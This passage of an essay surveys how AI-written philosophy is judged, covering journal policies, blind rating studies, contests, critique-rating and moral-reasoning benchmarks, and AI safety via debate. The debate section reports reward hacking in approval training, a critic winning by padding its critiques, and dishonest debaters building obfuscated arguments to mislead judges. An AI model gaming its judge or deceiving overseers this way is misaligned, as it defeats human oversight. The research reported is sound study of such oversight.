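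The journal then banned AI-authored content. According to the policy, as quoted in Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers. There are many other ways to spread knowledge but few to identify talent. Schwitzgebel cares about what readers can learn about a paper from its publication, whereas this policy concerns what they can learn about the author. The ban would therefore make sense even if AI wrote excellent papers, so it is no reason to think that Goldstein's paper was bad. The journal could also have addressed its concern by publishing AI papers in a separate section.

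The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* requires authors to declare all AI use, including which tools they used, when they used them and the exact wording of their prompts. It strongly discourages them from using AI to generate arguments, examples or summaries of other people's work. The more they do this, the more likely editors are to reject the paper without sending it to referees. The journal bases the policy partly on the view that philosophy is "conducted by persons, for persons" and aims at understanding rather than merely producing truths.

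Greco also values understanding but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks a philosophy paper, like a proof, is valuable because it helps readers understand something, so he is uncomfortable with rejecting a worthwhile one because an AI wrote it. He compares philosophers who would block such papers to a cancer researcher who doesn't want anyone else to find the cure. Daniel Groll replied that patients benefit from a cure without understanding it, but a philosophy paper is useful only to people who can appreciate it, and they may lose that ability if they stop doing philosophy themselves. Greco accepted much of this and suggested that philosophy might become for everyone what mathematics is for him, a subject he enjoys working through without expecting to discover anything new. Groll's point is a good reason for people to keep writing philosophy, but it doesn't show that journals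 must reject papers written by AI.

### Judging answers without knowing the author

If AI philosophy really is worse, experts should rate it lower when they don't know who wrote it. An early experiment tested something related, whether experts could tell a philosopher's answers from a model's. As Schwitzgebel recalled on his blog, The Splintered Mind (2025), he, Anna Strasser, Matthew Crosby and David Schwitzgebel trained GPT-3 further on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings in the early 2020s. They put the same ten questions to the model and to Dennett, then asked experts on his work to pick his answer from a set of five, of which the model had written four. The experts were right about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

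The test predates ChatGPT and measured how well a model could imitate Dennett. A model could have passed by copying his style, even if it got his reasons wrong, and a better philosopher than Dennett would have failed.

In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) had people rate quality instead. They recruited 16 philosophy scholars and students in China through social media, from undergraduates to professors. Each year from 2023 to 2025, the participants proposed questions they thought would best separate human answers from AI ones. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one randomly chosen question, and a language model answered every question. The participants then rated the answers without knowing the source, from 1 to 5 on six qualities they had chosen together.

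| Year | Model | Average score, AI | Average score, professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the AI scored higher on all six qualities. Its lead was largest for coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 to 3.6). It led 4.1 to 3.7 on philosophical depth.

Over the same three years, the participants became more sceptical in a different way. In 2023 a professor dismissed ChatGPT as "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 most participants were using AI as an assistant, for tasks such as sorting definitions of the sublime. In 2025 they were more familiar with it, but many now doubted in principle that it could do philosophy. One professor said that philosophy grows out of living in the world, which an AI doesn't do. A student who challenged a model's argument about free will found that the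 model only repeated itself or brought in an irrelevant theory.

The ratings are less reliable than they look in the table. The professors' average comes from only eleven answers a year, and because the model answered every question, the two averages may cover different questions. If the professors' scores typically differed from their average by half a point, that average would have a standard error of about 0.15 (0.5/√11), and the AI's lead of 0.44 in 2025 would probably be real. If they differed by a whole point, the lead could easily be due to chance. Meng and colleagues published no significance tests. Only 12 or 14 participants remained by 2025 (the paper's text and table give different numbers). The same eleven professors' scores also rose by almost half a point over the three years, so the questions may have become easier or the raters more generous. The AI's score rose by 1.5 points,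 which is too much for such changes alone to explain.

### Biased judges or the wrong criteria?

There are two main explanations for why people who rated AI answers so highly denied that AI could really philosophise. They may have been biased against AI but shown it only when they knew what they were judging. Or they may have used criteria that covered the form of good philosophy, such as clear structure, but not what they valued most.

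In their 2025 preprint, Meng and colleagues favour the second explanation, suggesting that AI may be good at imitating the form of deep thought without the real puzzlement behind it. A workshop version with fewer authors followed in 2026. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, quotes its conclusion that the participants had not updated their stable beliefs about AI as its performance improved. That sounds more like a criticism of the judges, though the workshop version also suggests that the study led them to think harder about what is distinctively human in philosophy. Weinberg mentions the less charitable possibility that philosophers were moving the goalposts, and suspects that both are partly true.

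The later version emphasizes that participants credited AI with originality. But originality was the AI's lowest-scoring quality in 2025 and its narrowest lead, so this is weak evidence that anyone was inconsistent. The interviews and ratings also covered different things. The student who attacked the argument about free will was complaining about how the model handled an objection, but the ratings covered single answers that nobody had challenged. A person can consistently think that AI writes good short answers and defends them badly.

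In Meincke and colleagues' study of ethical advice, fewer people found GPT-4's advice more useful than Appiah's once they knew its source, which is some evidence of bias. On Schwitzgebel's view, though, some adjustment of this kind is reasonable, because knowing that an AI wrote a text tells readers something about its likely quality. The adjustment should be larger for readers who have skimmed the text than for those who have studied it. If a philosopher spends a day on an argument and finds no fault, then calls it shallow on hearing that Claude wrote it, bias is the more likely explanation.

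Researchers could test the two explanations separately. They could look for bias by giving the same essay to two groups of philosophers and telling only one group that an AI wrote it. They could check whether the criteria reward form by including fluent essays, some by people and some by AI, that avoid the main objection. If these scored as highly for depth as essays that answered the objection, the criteria would be at fault. This problem may affect structured ratings of single critiques less than scores for whole essays.

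### Two contests

Two competitions will soon add to the evidence. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organise the AI Philosophy Competition, which Forethought funds. It closed to entries on 31 October 2026, and the results are due at the end of January 2027. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. An AI had to generate most of each essay, with some human guidance allowed, and entrants had to explain their method in a report. The best three essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is set aside for creative methods. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and Cian Dorr, along with Easwaran and Greco, who have been unimpressed by the AI papers they have seen as editors.

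AI agents could also enter if a human gave a real name and handled the correspondence. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an email from an agent called Clips, which had written an essay of about 2,300 words but had trouble with the requirement for a human custodian.

An excellent winning essay would show that AI, with some guidance, can write philosophy that leading philosophers admire. It would be much weaker evidence of the quality of the essay a reader gets by asking a chatbot one question. If only one AI essay in 50 were excellent, a contest with 200 entries would still have a 98% chance of receiving at least one (1 − 0.98^200). A disappointing winner would be more informative, because it would mean that even the best of many attempts fell short.

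The contest can't show whether AI writes better philosophy than people, since it includes no human essays and the judges know that AI wrote the entries. A prize also wouldn't show that the winning essay's conclusion is true.

The Marc Sanders Foundation's new prize for essays in the philosophy of mind comes closer to a blind comparison. Entrants may use AI but must remove anything that would reveal whether they did (Weinberg 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*). The judges could therefore compare human and AI-assisted essays without knowing which is which. But the foundation will also keep its traditional prize, which many people who write without AI may enter instead.

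The methodology reports could be the most useful product of the AI Philosophy Competition. If the winner had the central idea and used a model to write it up, the essay will be little evidence of whether AI can produce original philosophy. Other philosophers can run the winning method on new questions and count how many of the essays are good, provided the method is a set of instructions that anyone can follow.

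## Testing AI on the quality of arguments instead of their conclusions

A judge who scores a whole essay for depth has to weigh dozens of things at once. Cooper and colleagues gave their raters a smaller task. Each rater reads a position, which can be anything from one sentence to a long essay, and a critique that tries to refute it, then rates how good the critique is. An AI system rates the same critique, and it scores higher on the test the closer its rating is to the human's.

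The test relies on Cooper and colleagues' view that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, so that a follower of Epicurus and an opponent can agree on how serious an objection to him is. The team also assumes that judging arguments well helps people reach better conclusions, but supports this only by pointing out that people do use arguments to reach conclusions. But a model could rate every objection to Epicurus correctly and still be unable to combine them into an overall conclusion.

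### What the raters scored

The paper is dated September 2025, but the team didn't post it until July 2026, so its results are for models that are now more than a year old. The dataset at that point had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including ethics, the philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. The team took most of the positions from books, magazines, blogs and online forums. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques, and the team deliberately included some that its best AI judges disagreed about.

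Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Six people produced 1,458 ratings, and Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques. A short critique took 5 to 15 minutes to rate, and some took more than half an hour, according to the team's release note, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*.

| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
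| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good it is all told, starting from strength × centrality |

The case of the betrayed woman is a critique of Epicurus's first premise. His argument fails without that premise, so the critique's centrality is 1. If a rater gives the critique a strength of 0.6, strength times centrality is also 0.6, and someone who had found the argument completely convincing should now be only 40% confident in it.

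Raters often divide the credit between strength and centrality differently. For example, one position is that approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, is good partly because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about tactics. One critique is that someone who likes two candidates and hates a third still has to think tactically about whether to vote for one or both. Cooper gave this critique a centrality of 0.5 and a strength of 0.67, while another rater gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Multiplying the two scores gives about a third for each rater, and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall. The team therefore uses only the product when it compares ratings.

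Several rules are meant to stop raters from rewarding rhetoric. "Most philosophers think dualism is false" earns a strength of 0 as a critique of dualism, because it appeals to authority. A complaint that a position ignores "the nuanced complexities of the issue" counts as dead weight unless the critique names a specific complexity. A dense but rigorous proof would usually score 1 for clarity, even if it is hard to read. Style still has some influence, because the instructions let insight and good writing raise a middling critique's overall score from about 0.5 to 0.6.

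### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers, following David Hume, think that no claim about what ought to be the case follows from claims about what is the case. One position in the dataset tries to prove them wrong, using characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

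The argument is valid, and both premises seem factual. The first is about what someone believes, and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

Premise 1 contains the word "ought", but it only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. It would be just as true if Bertie had no duty to marry anyone, just as "some people believe that the Earth is flat" is true whatever the Earth's shape. One plausible-sounding critique is that the argument fails because this premise already contains an "ought". The three experts who rated the critique gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. The model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, explaining that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content".

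Another critique begins with the same sentence but identifies premise 2 as the problem. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes that people ought to do something, they ought to do it. Premise 2 therefore implies a moral claim, even though it contains no moral word. The experts scored this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Both critiques conclude that the argument fails to derive an "ought" from an "is", so a rater who judged them by their conclusion would have given them the same score. The experts gave the two critiques scores almost as far apart as the scale allows. A philosopher who thinks an "ought" can be derived some other way could agree with those scores, because the better critique refutes only this attempt.

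Cooper and colleagues describe Opus 4's mistake as fairly typical, in that the model reached a verdict without thinking much. When they first showed models examples of good ratings, the models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these mistakes.

The example is also unusually easy for people to agree on, because little remains to argue about once someone has pointed out what premise 2 implies. The case of the betrayed woman is harder to agree on, because a reader has to decide how bad her situation seems.

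### Turning ratings into a score

Cooper and colleagues' main measure uses only the order in which a model ranks critiques of the same position. For each pair that the model puts in the wrong order, they take the gap between the two human scores. The model's error on that position is

(sum of the gaps for wrongly ordered pairs) / (number of pairs).

A tie counts as half a mistake. The team then averages the errors over all positions. We can call the result the pairwise error.

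Suppose an expert gives three critiques scores of 1, 0.3 and 0, and a model gives them 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6. The model has wrongly ranked the worst critique above the middle one. The expert's scores for those two differ by 0.3 and there are three pairs, so the error is 0.3/3, or 0.1. If the model had given the worst critique 0.95, it would also have ranked it above the best one, and the error would be (0.3 + 1)/3, or about 0.43. The error is therefore much larger when a model ranks a terrible critique above an excellent one than when it misorders two of similar quality.

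A model can rank two critiques correctly and still misjudge both. If Opus 4 had given the better critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument 0.95, its pairwise error would have been zero, even though it had rated a worthless critique as excellent. A model that gave the worse critique 0.5 and the better one 0.6 would also have had no error. This matters when a reader asks a model whether a single objection to Epicurus works, because there is no second objection to rank it against.

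The team therefore also measures how far a model's ratings are from the human ones. We can call this the rating distance. It is a weighted average of the differences, in which the overall score counts for half, the product of strength and centrality for a fifth, correctness and clarity for a tenth each, and dead weight and single issue for a twentieth each. Opus 4 rated the bad critique higher than Cooper did, by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, so its rating distance was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. The human rater who gave the critique 0.05 had a rating distance of 0.045.

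### How well models judge arguments

The table shows results for some of the models in the 2025 paper, scored mainly against Cooper's own ratings. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Model | Pairwise error | Rating distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | not reported |

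Random ratings get about half of all pairs wrong, so their error of 0.173 implies that the average gap between two critiques was about 0.35. GPT-5's error is 23% of that gap, which means it put about 77% of pairs in the right order, weighting each pair by its gap, compared with 50% for guessing. That is clearly better than chance but far from reliable. The margins of error are about 0.016 to 0.024 either way, so the difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 could be luck.

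Newer and larger models usually did better, but letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. It reduced Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. This result led the team to guess, as mentioned earlier, that practice on mathematics and code carries over poorly to philosophy.

Models have improved since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger version of the LMCA dataset, with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. The dataset makes up 60% of the paper's index of conceptual reasoning. Another 20% comes from a consistency test, which checks, for example, that a model never rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The last 20% comes from multiple-choice questions in decision theory, of which Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly.

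As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91, because human ratings are noisy. If Opus 5 did about as well as Fable 5 on decision theory and scored anywhere from 50 to 100 on consistency, its score on LMCA alone would be between about 57 and 73, below LMCA's estimated ceiling of 85. Scores on the index have risen steadily since late 2024, and the team loosely expects models to start approaching LMCA's ceiling around the middle of 2027. All the models ran at their highest effort settings, so we can't tell from these results whether extra reasoning now helps.

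The LMCA score uses a different measure from the 2025 results. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Rating every critique 0.2 too high would not change the correlation, so a model can get a high LMCA score, like a low pairwise error, even if it rates every critique too high.

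### How far the raters agree

Cooper's ratings are a useful standard only if other careful people would give similar ones. Three colleagues rated some of the same critiques. For those critiques, the 2025 paper compares how far the colleagues' ratings were from her first ratings with how far GPT-5's were.

| Second rater | Critiques rated by both | Rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
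|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The people agreed with Cooper more than the best model did, though not by a huge margin. Some of the disagreement among people came from slips. The team had four to six people rate 52 critiques independently, then spend seven or eight hours discussing them in meetings. The raters were told to change a rating only because of a point about the critique itself, not just because others disagreed. Before the discussion, the raters' average distances from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. These figures slightly overstate the people's agreement, because each rater's own final scores are part of the average.

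The discussion also gave some direct support to the idea behind the dataset, though only from a single case. Raters held opposite views about whether one critique's conclusion was correct but largely agreed about how strong the critique was.

Only three large disagreements remained at the end. One was over a critique of the view that a lack of money doesn't make people less free, only less able to use their freedom, because only other people's actions can restrict freedom. The critique compares a person born without legs to one whose government removes their legs at birth. According to the critique, it is odd to call the first free to walk and the second unfree when both live with the same constraint. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. They disagreed about how compelling the comparison is.

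Raters also disagreed about what the position already takes into account. The position proposes that the state relocate households until every district matches the country's ethnic proportions. The critique objects that people have a right to choose where they live. Ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, depending on whether raters thought anyone proposing this would already have considered that right and decided to override it.

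Cooper and colleagues found that differences in how people read a text caused more trouble than differences in intuition. They plan to reduce the differences in reading with clearer rules and positions that contain more background. Differences in intuition will be harder to remove, and much of philosophy depends on intuition. The case of the betrayed woman is the same kind of critique as the one about legs. An Epicurean who feels no pull from it may rate it 0.3 and an opponent 0.8, even if both read it equally carefully.

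### What a model might learn instead

Agreement between raters shows that their ratings aren't just noise, but it can't reveal a mistake they all make. If every rater undervalued arguments from religious experience, for example, they would agree about those arguments, and a model that valued them correctly would lose points. The raters are colleagues with many of the same interests, so they probably share some blind spots. By the formula used earlier for advisers, four raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

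The larger version still relies heavily on Cooper, who rated all but 16 of its 1,461 critiques. She rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the best AI judges. This is a sensible way to catch slips, but it misses mistakes she shares with the AI judges. Raters from rival philosophical schools would be a better check. If Kantians and utilitarians gave similar scores to critiques of utilitarianism, the ratings would be much harder to attribute to taste.

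Raters' standards may also shift over time. The philosophers in Meng's study "sharpened the boundaries" of what they counted as genuinely philosophical, in a phrase that Weinberg quotes. If people who rate critiques do the same, new ratings won't be comparable with old ones.

These problems would be more serious if developers used the ratings to train models. The models would be trained to win the approval of unusually careful raters, and would learn their tastes along with their skill. For now, the team shares the data only on request, which makes models less likely to have already seen the answers but also makes the results harder for outsiders to reproduce. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used the dataset to compare models before and after further training, but had to write its own version of the seven-scale instructions because the originals weren't available. As a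 result, its scores can't be compared directly with the published ones.

Style is another problem. The AI-written critiques in the 2025 dataset are weak more often than the others, and the long ones that the team wrote are almost always strong. The raters couldn't see who had written a critique, but they could often guess. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well "in meaningless ways" by learning these patterns. For example, if a position has one long critique by a philosopher and one short critique by a chatbot, a program that only counted words would usually rank them correctly.

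The team could measure how much this matters by scoring a program that uses only features such as length and vocabulary. If it did nearly as well as GPT-5, the test would be a poor measure of reasoning. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* used 763 critiques that were all written by people, so a model can't gain points by spotting AI prose, but it could still pick out the team's own long critiques.

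Judging arguments is also different from producing them. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), models produce definitions, find counterexamples and repair the definitions, as Socrates and his companions do with justice in Plato's *Republic*. Cooper and colleagues can use LMCA to test a similar skill. One model writes a new critique of a position, and another rates it after seeing the existing critiques and their human ratings. They report that the model's ratings are fairly accurate, though these ratings don't yet count toward the index.

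AI judges are less trustworthy without human ratings to guide them. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found that leading models often agreed strongly when they judged AI debaters, partly because some belonged to the same model family. Their consensus didn't reliably match the official scores.

### Checklists for moral reasoning

For *MoReBench* (2025), Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write checklists for 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show they care. Most of the 23,018 criteria describe something a good answer should do, such as identify a particular consideration, and others describe something it should avoid. Each criterion is weighted by importance. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each one, and an answer that does everything right scores 100.

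Models that did well on mathematics, code and science didn't reliably do well on these dilemmas. That fits the worry that skill at checkable problems doesn't carry over to other kinds of problem. Chiu's team also found that models favoured some moral theories, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, over others.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the checklists made models look worse than they are. They asked models to write checklists, as the experts had done. On 100 of the dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored between 68 and 72 for their ordinary answers, but their checklists captured 84–89% of what was in the experts' checklists. The models could list considerations that they had left out of their answers, and leaving some out is reasonable, since a good answer doesn't have to mention everything.

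Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the experts' criteria were too specific. Experts were instructed to write criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the criteria in the public half of the dataset as breaking this rule, and it proposed more general versions for Gemini 3.1 Pro to review. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among those 13, but every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points, so there is no sign that their role in the rewording gave them an advantage.

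The original scores are therefore poor evidence that models reason badly about morality, but the new scores are also weak evidence that they reason well. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on the reworded checklists, higher than the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify and organise the relevant considerations. The new criteria may instead be so general that almost any sensible answer meets them. No philosophers answered the same dilemmas under the same conditions, so we don't know what a good human score would be.

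A checklist can show whether an answer mentions something, but it is less suited to showing whether the answer deals with it well. Suppose a criterion for essays on Epicurus were "considers harms that a person never experiences". An essay could meet it by describing the betrayed woman and then dismissing the example with a terrible argument. Zhu and Lazar accept a version of this point, saying that testing whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning would require checks for fallacies and coherence that checklists don't provide. Cooper and colleagues' ratings do assess whether a point succeeds, but under them a critique can get full marks for one good point while ignoring everything else that matters. A checklist would catch those omissions.

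### Separating style from reasoning

Researchers can also test directly whether style affects ratings by rewording an argument without changing its content. An editor could rewrite an AI's essay in short, plain sentences that preserve every premise and step. New raters would then score it without seeing the original. If the score fell a lot, the original raters had probably been responding to the style.

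Some experiments have come close to testing the quality of arguments instead of their conclusions. Röttger and colleagues compared people's political paragraphs with AI versions, but the AI could add content as well as improve the wording. Zhu and Lazar found that the wording of a checklist affects how often answers meet it. When an expert's criterion and a model's criterion covered roughly the same moral point, the same answers met the expert's version 81.4% of the time and the model's 89.4%. The experts' versions often added small requirements, such as that a solution be both "suitable and humane".

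In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) checked their own test for a similar problem. The test measures whether a model can take a moral principle, identify what matters in a situation and lay out the steps to a verdict. After testing twelve models, they varied the answer format, the framing of the questions and whether the model saw the source text, to see whether the test measured reasoning or format.

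A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so the simplest control for style is a penalty for length. A stricter version of MoReBench multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length of its answers in characters. A model that averages 70 with 2,000-character answers scores 35, below a model that averages 45 with 1,000-character answers. This discourages padding, but it also penalises an essay for taking the space to answer a serious objection.

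An editor who rewrites an argument in plain prose may damage it by accident, for example by changing "being dead" to "death" in Epicurus's second premise. A second philosopher would have to confirm that the two versions make the same argument.

In a planted-flaw test, the researcher makes the opposite change by inserting an error into a good argument and leaving the style alone. She doesn't need to know whether the conclusion is true, because she knows what error she inserted. Cooper and colleagues cite collections of this general kind, including one with annotated errors in subjects with clear answers and one for spotting fallacies such as circular reasoning. Their own two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument come close to a planted-flaw test in philosophy. The critiques share an opening and differ mainly in which premise they criticize, and Opus 4 gave the flawed one a score of 0.9.

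Chiu's team ran a broader test. For 30 dilemmas, six experts each wrote answers of deliberately low, medium and high quality, about 500 words long. Checklist scores differed significantly between the three levels. This is reassuring, but a deliberately bad answer probably has many faults, including missing considerations that are easy to detect with a checklist. A harder test would be to include a single false premise in an otherwise excellent answer.

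The plain-rewriting and planted-flaw tests are most informative together. Suppose raters give an essay 0.8. If they give a plain version 0.75 and a polished version with a fatal flaw 0.2, they are mostly responding to the reasoning. If they give the plain version 0.5 and the flawed one 0.7, they are mostly responding to the style, and any model trained on their ratings would do the same.

Researchers can also have the same writer argue for both sides. Chiu's team had five other experts write high-quality answers to the same 30 dilemmas, defending the opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that is not statistically significant. So the checklists don't seem to favour one conclusion strongly, though 30 dilemmas are too few to rule out a small bias. An AI judge produced these scores, so they don't measure how much the answers would have persuaded human readers.

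Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested human readers by having a model argue for conspiracy theories to some and against them to others. A similar test in philosophy could have a model defend Epicurus to one group of readers and attack him to another. Suppose the defence moves readers 14 points toward his conclusion and the attack moves them 10 points away from it. The model then moves readers 12 points on average, with 2 points more when it defends Epicurus and 2 points less when it attacks him. The defence may move readers further because Epicurus has the better case, because the model argues better for views it favours, or because readers had more room to move in that direction.

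Equal effects would be just as ambiguous, because the two sides might have equally good arguments. Planting a flaw helps here too. If the defence of Epicurus still moved readers 14 points after a philosopher had broken one of its steps, the quality of that step did not affect how far the defence moved them.

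## Debate, track records and formal proof as checks

A philosopher who plants a flaw in an argument, or rates a critique of it, has to understand the argument well. That gets harder as AI systems write philosophy that few people can follow. Some proposed checks require less of the human. People could have a second AI attack the argument, trust only AIs that have done well on checkable questions, let AIs grade one another, or have a computer check the logic.

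### Two AIs and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AIs by having them argue against each other. Two AIs take turns making short statements about a question, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. If one claimed that nobody in the ancient world criticised Epicurus, the other could name Plutarch, and the judge would only have to look up Plutarch.

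The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues showed that an idealised debate between perfect debaters lets a judge with limited time answer any question in a class called PSPACE. This class covers problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the judge could answer only questions in NP, where someone can supply a proof that is quick to check. Mathematicians believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people can judge real debates.

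Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got an encouraging early result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges chose between two possible answers to questions about science-fiction stories. The AI debaters had the story, but the judges didn't. Each debate lasted three rounds, and software marked which quotations really came from the story. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, and 60% with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

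Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. This made AI judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser but more accurate when they heard a debate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. This result is the best evidence so far that competition can make persuasive AI useful to someone who wants the truth.

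The marked quotations probably helped a lot. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story to fit it. The full passages served a similar purpose in Chandna's repaired experiment, but two AIs debating whether death is bad have no such text to quote from.

Later experiments gave judges less evidence, and the gains shrank. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology, with no hidden text. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, which is still not far above guessing, while a single adviser made no clear difference. Among AI judges,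 GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

People's existing views also affect how much debate helps them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19 better than a single adviser did, but the benefit was greatest for those who already accepted the scientific consensus. Philosophy has few consensus views for a reader to start from.

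Rhetoric can still sway people when an opponent can reply to it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each read one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the team had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to stick in the reader's mind. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it accused the real culprit. The team kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

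The judges in that study were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because there were only four stories and the order never changed within a story. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke second may just have been harder.

The experiments so far used debate to help a judge decide. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model, as the original proposal intended. RLAIF is approval training with an AI as the rater, and reward hacking means learning to score well without doing the task well. The model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker AI judge rewarded solutions it believed were right. As training went on, the judge approved more solutions while fewer of them were correct. With an added critic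 that argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when correct answers were rewarded directly.

The critic could also win unfairly. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favored longer ones. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, though Kenton and colleagues note that the limit also stops the critic from explaining difficult points. Someone could describe the betrayed woman in 150 words, but many philosophical objections need more.

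### When nobody can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano described a more basic problem in *Debate update* (2020), after running debates between people about physics puzzles. A dishonest debater could often build what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

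Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick test proves that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has published those numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that it has no smaller factors because it has none below a certain number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to find the factors to say reliably which one. The dishonest debater can also claim that a step in the honest proof must be wrong, although he can't tell which. Barnes and Christiano don't think a judge would fall for this example, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing. But as far as they could tell, someone could build an argument of this kind for every physics question they studied, and those arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

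A judge can't tell whether a long argument holds by checking a few steps, because hardly anyone can look at a step and tell whether it is 99% or 99.9% likely to be right. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps and errors are independent, the conclusion is about 90% likely to follow when each step is 99.9% likely to be right, but only about 37% likely when each is 99% likely to be right.

Philosophy has had an argument like this since antiquity. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so after 999,999 removals the single remaining grain is a heap. Nobody believes the conclusion, but philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with the argument. Some hold that one of the removals turns the heap into something else, and that nobody can know which. If they are right, an honest debater could never point to the bad step.

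*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules. One debater splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other only has to give a probability for each. The first debater then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. If neither debater can find a flaw, the second can give low probabilities and win, so an obfuscated argument no longer succeeds.

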